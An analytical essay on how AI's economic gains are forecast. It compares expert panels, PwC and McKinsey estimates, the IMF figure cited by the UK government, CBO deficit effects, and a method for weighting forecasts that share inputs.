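A survey of AI researchers conducted in 2016 and published in 2018 gave a median date of 2061 for AI that outperforms people at every task, and a 2023 survey gave 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the shift reflects updated beliefs or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit would explain only the second date, which was 24 years away, since the first was 45 years away. Different people answered each survey, so the median could have moved without anyone revising a forecast.

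Researchers can rule this out by surveying the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did so first, with AI researchers who answered in 2016 and again in 2019. Their forecasts of human-level AI stayed about the same.

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly over three years. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

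Individual forecasts changed much less uniformly. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by as much. One point is the distance between credit cards and electricity, so about a quarter of the panel changed their forecasts drastically. If they had mainly been responding to shared news about AI, most of these large changes should have been in the same direction. Some of the movement is probably noise from people answering a vague question differently on different days.

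The superforecasters' larger rise brought them closer to the experts. They may have been herding, or responding sensibly after AI had kept exceeding their expectations. One repeat isn't enough to tell which, but LEAP collects a probability for each level of the scale, so after a few more rounds researchers could apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to each person's forecasts.

Wording can also distort such comparisons. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in its treatment of the scenario question. The question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, whatever probability they give to rapid progress itself. If the February wave kept this wording, it could explain part of the economists' higher figure for rapid progress.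 However, the public gave nearly the same answers in both surveys, which is evidence against this explanation.

### What a panel adds to an institution's forecast

The most useful thing panels add is a range, which most institutions don't give. The median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2025–29 are 1.0% and 4.0%. A later revision from 2.5% to 3.3%, the forecast for rapid AI progress, would be well inside that range, so it wouldn't suggest over-reaction. Panels also give a forecast for each level of AI progress, so a reader who thinks AI is advancing faster than the panel assumed can reweight the scenarios instead of making a new forecast.

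Panels share much of the institutions' evidence. Karger and colleagues identified many of the AI economists through their publications on AI, so some may have written the studies that official forecasters use as inputs. Karger and colleagues have also presented the work at CBO. If CBO raises its growth forecast next year, outsiders won't easily know whether the panel or new data prompted the change. Panellists have little reason to be more careful than officials, since the organisers paid them by the hour and gave prizes for the best explanations, not for accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on risks up to 2100, so a good score in 2030 would be weak evidence of an accurate forecast for 2050.

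AI systems may soon make panels cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. An institution could use them to update its forecast every week instead of every year. But Alexander lists conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, among the open problems. Growth under rapid AI progress is one such question, and forecasts of it are hard to score, whether people or machines make them, because at most one of the three scenarios will come true.

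## How strategies use these forecasts and how to weight them

Government strategies rarely quote the panels' probabilities. They more often cite dollar estimates of AI's economic gains, and the most popular estimates come from two consultancies that published them before ChatGPT existed. In 2017 PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. A year later the McKinsey Global Institute put the gain at about $13 trillion. Quoting such a figure in a speech does little harm, but a finance ministry that relies on it in a budget may spend money that never arrives.

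### How the consultancies reached their totals

PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) estimates how AI affects productivity, using past data and the firm's earlier work on which jobs machines could do. PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer also scored products on how far AI could improve them, tailor them to each buyer or save the buyer's time. PwC then put these results, with assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, into a model of the world economy, which projects GDP in 2030 up to 14% above a baseline of $114 trillion.

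Better and more varied products account for $9.1 trillion of PwC's total. Most other forecasts leave this effect out, and PwC found it hard to convert its quality scores into money because there was little research to rely on. Without this effect, the gain is $6.6 trillion, or 5.8% of the baseline. That is 0.43% a year over 13 years, close to the median of about 0.5 points in the BIS's review of published estimates. PwC's total is unusually high mainly because it includes the product effect, which has the weakest evidence of any part of the forecast.

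McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* bases its $13 trillion estimate on a simulation of how companies adopt five kinds of AI, including computer vision and virtual assistants. In the average simulation, about 70% of companies use at least one kind by 2030, and fewer than half use all five throughout the business. The simulation counts gains through seven channels, including automation, innovation and competition between firms, and subtracts the costs of the transition.

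McKinsey describes its $13 trillion forecast as 16% of GDP, while PwC describes its larger $15.7 trillion forecast as 14%. The baselines differ because McKinsey compared its gain with GDP at the time (13/0.16 is about $81 trillion), and PwC used GDP in 2030. On PwC's baseline, McKinsey's gain is 11%. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) found it noteworthy that the two totals were so close despite different data and methods. This closeness is weaker support for the forecasts than it seems, because PwC got more than half of its total from consumers, while McKinsey concentrated on what happens inside and between firms.

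McKinsey's 2023 estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year covers only generative AI in 63 business uses, such as drafting code or answering customers, and has no target date, so the apparent cut of at least two-thirds is not a like-for-like revision. McKinsey adds this estimate to $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion from other kinds of AI and data analysis, a category it put at $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion in 2017. The closest like-for-like comparison is therefore a rise of about 15% at both ends of the range. Such an even rise could simply come from applying the old estimate to a larger economy.

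| Forecast | Headline gain | AI covered | Date | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | up to $15.7 trillion (14%) | AI introduced from 2017 | 2030 | output in 2030 without it |
| McKinsey, 2018 | $13 trillion (16%) | five kinds | 2030 | output at the time |
| McKinsey, 2023 | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | generative AI, 63 uses | none | added to gains from other AI |
| PwC, 2025 | 1%, 8% or 15% | AI in three scenarios | 2035 | growth as usual without AI |

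The 2023 report also includes a figure that would suit a finance ministry better. McKinsey estimates that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2040, if people whose work it takes over move to work at least as productive as their work in 2022.

*Value in motion*, PwC's latest study, shows how narrow the firm's first range was. In 2018, PwC's most pessimistic test assumed that the world would take ten years longer to adopt AI, and still produced a gain of 9.8% in 2030. The new study considers AI and climate change together and builds scenarios around trust and cooperation. According to the news site Our Today, it puts the gain by 2035 at about 15% in the best scenario, 8% in a middle one and 1% in the worst. The top of the range has hardly moved, but the bottom has fallen by nine-tenths. The new method may explain much of that drop, but anyone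 who relied on the old range had no warning that the gain could be close to zero.

### Potential and prediction

Both firms sell advice on AI. PwC wrote that it was helping clients use its findings and that its 2017 report made a compelling case for investing in AI. In McKinsey's simulation, early adopters could double their cash flow by 2030, while companies that don't adopt AI lose about 20% of theirs, which gives companies a strong reason to hire consultants. This commercial interest probably affects which questions the firms choose to answer.

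PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes its result as the potential "size of the economic prize" and not as a forecast of growth, because wars, trade disputes or financial crises could cancel it out. McKinsey likewise calls its simulation a guide to potential. The distinction is fair, and a company deciding whether to look into AI at all may want to know the potential gain. But nobody can show that an estimate of potential was wrong, since any shortfall can be blamed on slow adoption or bad luck, so it shouldn't be averaged with forecasts.

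The distinction is also easily lost. When PwC published its result, it wrote that GDP "could be up to" 14% higher. That same month, *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017), an article on the World Economic Forum's website, stated that GDP will be 14% higher.

### Britain's 1.5 percentage points

The British government published its plan for AI in January 2025. Its press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year "if AI is fully embraced". The government valued this at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade.

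The estimate comes from a box in the IMF's April 2024 *World Economic Outlook*. IMF staff put the gain for Britain at 0.9% to 1.5% a year and for the world at 0.1% to 0.8%. They used a model that compares the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted to it, in two scenarios where AI mostly helps skilled workers. The second scenario also assumes a larger productivity boost and presumably produces the top of each range.

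The IMF did not include the gain in its own forecast for Britain. Its regular review of the British economy, *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (July 2024), refers to the same box but lists AI adoption as a factor that could push growth above the forecast. The government's "if" was therefore a reasonable summary of the IMF's position, although it left out the 0.9%.

Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that the IMF estimated AI could boost productivity by 1.5 points every year, omitting both "as much as" and the condition. ChannelWeb's *UK government unveils multibillion-pound AI investment plan to boost national capacity* misreported £47 billion a year as £47 billion over the whole decade.

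Even the government's conversion into pounds is doubtful, because it seems to understate the gain its own source implied. £47 billion is roughly 1.5% of Britain's annual output of about £3 trillion, which is the gain from a single year of faster growth. But the gains accumulate to about 16% of output after ten years, so the average benefit over the ten years would be around £250 billion a year.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers, states that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. The footnote for that figure cites *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First about a company that sells AI. The plan doesn't use the IMF's figure, which the government published on the same day. If the £400 billion is a yearly amount, it is 13% of output in about five years,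 or 2.5% a year, well above the top of the IMF's range.

IMF staff have since become much more cautious. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year for British total factor productivity. Multiplying by 1.5 to convert this to labour productivity gives at most 0.75 points, still below the bottom of the 2024 range. The new range comes from the task-based method that IMF staff used for Europe, so the fall mostly reflects a different model, not bad news about AI.

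The accuracy of the £400 billion forecast hardly matters for the plan, because none of the 50 recommendations depends on the figure. Clifford argues instead that the risks of preparing too little for AI are much greater than those of preparing too much. Ministers used the forecasts to promote a policy they could have justified without them. Accuracy matters more to a government that counts on the money.

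### What a tenth of a point costs

According to CSIS, CBO's published estimates imply that a change of 0.1 percentage points in yearly productivity growth, sustained for ten years, would shift total US deficits by about $300 billion. CBO now adds 0.1 points for AI, so that adjustment is worth roughly the same amount.

Such a small change in growth matters because it accumulates. Output is 0.1% higher in the first year, 0.2% in the second and 1% in the tenth, which adds up to 5.5% of one year's output. US output averages about $39 trillion a year over the decade, so the extra output is $2.1 trillion, and about 14 cents of each extra dollar goes towards reducing the deficit. If the expected gain never comes, only 11% (6/55) of the shortfall falls in the first three years and about half (27/55) in the last three, so the budget can look sound for years before the error becomes obvious.

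CSIS criticises forecasters for counting on AI's gains too early. US labour productivity grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, but CSIS attributes the pickup to firms shedding spare staff they had kept on during the pandemic. Growth in hours worked slowed sharply while output grew at about its old pace, and the industries that had kept the most spare workers cut back the most. CSIS estimates that the government would borrow an extra $1.1 trillion over ten years if half of this adjustment reverses as hiring recovers, and $2.2 trillion if all of it does.

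The larger sum is equivalent to about 0.7 points of growth a year, seven times CBO's addition for AI. It is the cost of assuming that the whole recent pickup will last. If AI alone disappoints, the loss is closer to $300 billion, so the CSIS criticism applies more to politicians who expect a boom than to CBO. Leaving out a likely gain would also be an error, but governments find it easier to spend an unexpected surplus than to close an unexpected deficit.

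Some politicians and business leaders expect AI to repair public finances. Elon Musk has called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the US debt crisis. In July 2026, Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash examined this idea in a Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* A productivity surge could cut the yearly deficit from around 6% of GDP to as little as 2% by 2036, partly by raising tax revenue and partly by making health care cheaper to administer.

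However, side effects could cancel more than half of this saving. For example, Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, writes that better medicine could mean 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, all drawing pensions and health benefits. Income could also shift from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes less. Fortune (2026) reports the paper's conclusion that AI is unlikely to close the gap fully, even in optimistic scenarios.

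The $2.2 trillion in Bove's headline is a reduction in the 2036 deficit, not in the national debt. CSIS's $2.2 trillion is an unrelated figure for the extra borrowing over ten years if the productivity pickup reverses.

The productivity surge would have to be very large. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) calculates that productivity growth one percentage point faster, similar to the boom of the late 1990s, would raise tax revenue by $834 billion in 2036. That is 1.8% of GDP and only a fifth of the deficit that Reason projects. At this rate, achieving the Brookings saving of nearly 5% of GDP from tax revenue alone would take more than 2.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year.

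Third Way's budget plan for Democrats nevertheless counts on AI to reduce the deficit by 0.8% of GDP by 2035, which is 15% of the reduction needed to reach its target. Reason calculates that this requires growth about 0.4 points faster, four times what CBO adds. Third Way took its number from the Budget Lab at Yale. But Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) explains that the Yale economists had put other people's productivity predictions into a simple model and were not making a forecast. Third Way's text presents the gain as conditional, but its deficit target depends on it. If the gain doesn't come, Congress will have to find the missing 15% elsewhere.

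### Counting forecasts that share inputs

A ministry that wants to use these forecasts has to decide how many it really has. When several rely on the same studies, their errors go in the same direction and averaging doesn't remove them. If n forecasts are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

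The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the group is worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When equally accurate forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.8, five of them are equivalent to 1.19 independent forecasts, ten to 1.22 and a hundred to 1.25, so collecting more of the same kind adds almost no information. Adding one equally accurate but independent forecast to the ten raises the total from 1.2 to 2.2. The most accurate weighted average gives the new forecast 45% of the weight and divides the other 55% among the ten, while a simple average of all eleven would give it 9%.

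Nobody can measure ρ until the ten-year outcomes are known, but a reader can estimate it from the inputs. Suppose errors in the adoption rate cause 70% of the variation in a task-based forecast, and errors in exposure and in the saving per task cause 15% each. If two institutions share the adoption rate and the saving but judge exposure separately, their errors have a correlation of about 0.85. If they share only the saving, the correlation is 0.15. It is therefore more useful to know where an institution got its most uncertain input than how many inputs it borrowed.

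Sometimes the overlap is complete. ITU (2018), a paper on AI and the world economy from the UN telecommunications agency, thanks the McKinsey Global Institute and models AI adoption and absorption the same way McKinsey does, so a strategy that cites both is relying on one forecast.

The formula treats all forecasts as equally accurate, so a reader should also consider each one's horizon, past revisions and range. A forecast of data centre spending next year can guide an electricity company's plans for that year, but it is little help in predicting tax revenue in 2035. Past revisions show the minimum uncertainty. If an institution has published both 1.5 and 0.1 points for the same country within about two years, as IMF staff have for Britain, a sensible range includes both, whatever the reason for the change. When a forecast has no range, the spread of other estimates can substitute for one,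 though it is wide. Bellon and colleagues found published gains from below 1% to 35% over a decade.

### A ministry's tax cut

A hypothetical country has output of €1,000 billion a year, and its government collects 40 cents of each extra euro of output. Ministers want to cut taxes by €8 billion a year, or €80 billion over ten years, and expect growth from AI to pay for it.

The finance ministry has seven estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Five come from task-based models with shared inputs and average 0.3 points. A survey of the country's firms suggests 0.15. A consultancy's forecast of the total gain, similar to PwC's 14% by 2030, works out at 1 point a year. The simple average of the seven is 0.38. At that rate, output would be 0.38% higher in the first year and 3.8% higher in the tenth, bringing in about €83 billion over the decade, which seems enough to cover the tax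 cut.

But the consultancy's figure measures potential, so the ministry should use it as the top of the range and leave it out of the average. The five models, with a correlation of 0.8, count as 1.2 forecasts, and the survey counts as one. The weighted average is

(1.19 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.15)/2.19 = 0.23

At 0.23 points, the extra revenue is only €51 billion. The table compares the immediate tax cut with an alternative in which the government each year gives back half of the extra revenue that has actually arrived.

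| AI adds to yearly growth | Extra revenue over ten years | Left after cutting taxes now | Left after giving back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | €0 | −€80 billion | €0 |
| 0.23 points | €51 billion | −€29 billion | €25 billion |
| 1 point | €220 billion | €140 billion | €110 billion |

Under the gradual cut, the budget is never in deficit, and in the best case the government gives up €30 billion compared with cutting taxes now, all of which goes to taxpayers. The ministry doesn't have to work out how much of the growth came from AI, since the revenue is worth the same whatever caused it. But it does have to avoid mistaking a stock market boom for lasting growth. Capital gains taxes contributed most to the rise in US revenue in the 1990s, according to Brookings research that Bove cites, and the budget improvement disappeared within a decade. The rule should therefore leave out capital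 gains taxes and use an average of several years.

Some decisions hardly depend on the forecast. Filiz Unsal of the OECD told The Financial Express that an AI surge which also raised employment would lower public debt in OECD countries in 2036 from roughly 150% of output to roughly 140%. Debt is 110% now, so governments that want to stop it rising need other measures with or without the surge. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, compare scenarios with different combinations of faster growth, job losses and inequality, and recommend looking for policies that work reasonably well in all of them.

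Clearer rules for using AI are a good policy candidate because they cost little even if AI turns out to add almost nothing to output. Bellon and colleagues estimate that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills would together raise Britain's output gain from AI by two-thirds. Training costs more than clarifying rules, so it needs a closer look.

Waiting for evidence also carries risks, and Clifford's argument about preparing too little is strongest where preparation takes years. A country that delays connecting data centres to its electricity grid can't catch up quickly if the higher forecasts prove right. The argument doesn't support a tax cut, because parliament can pass one in any year.
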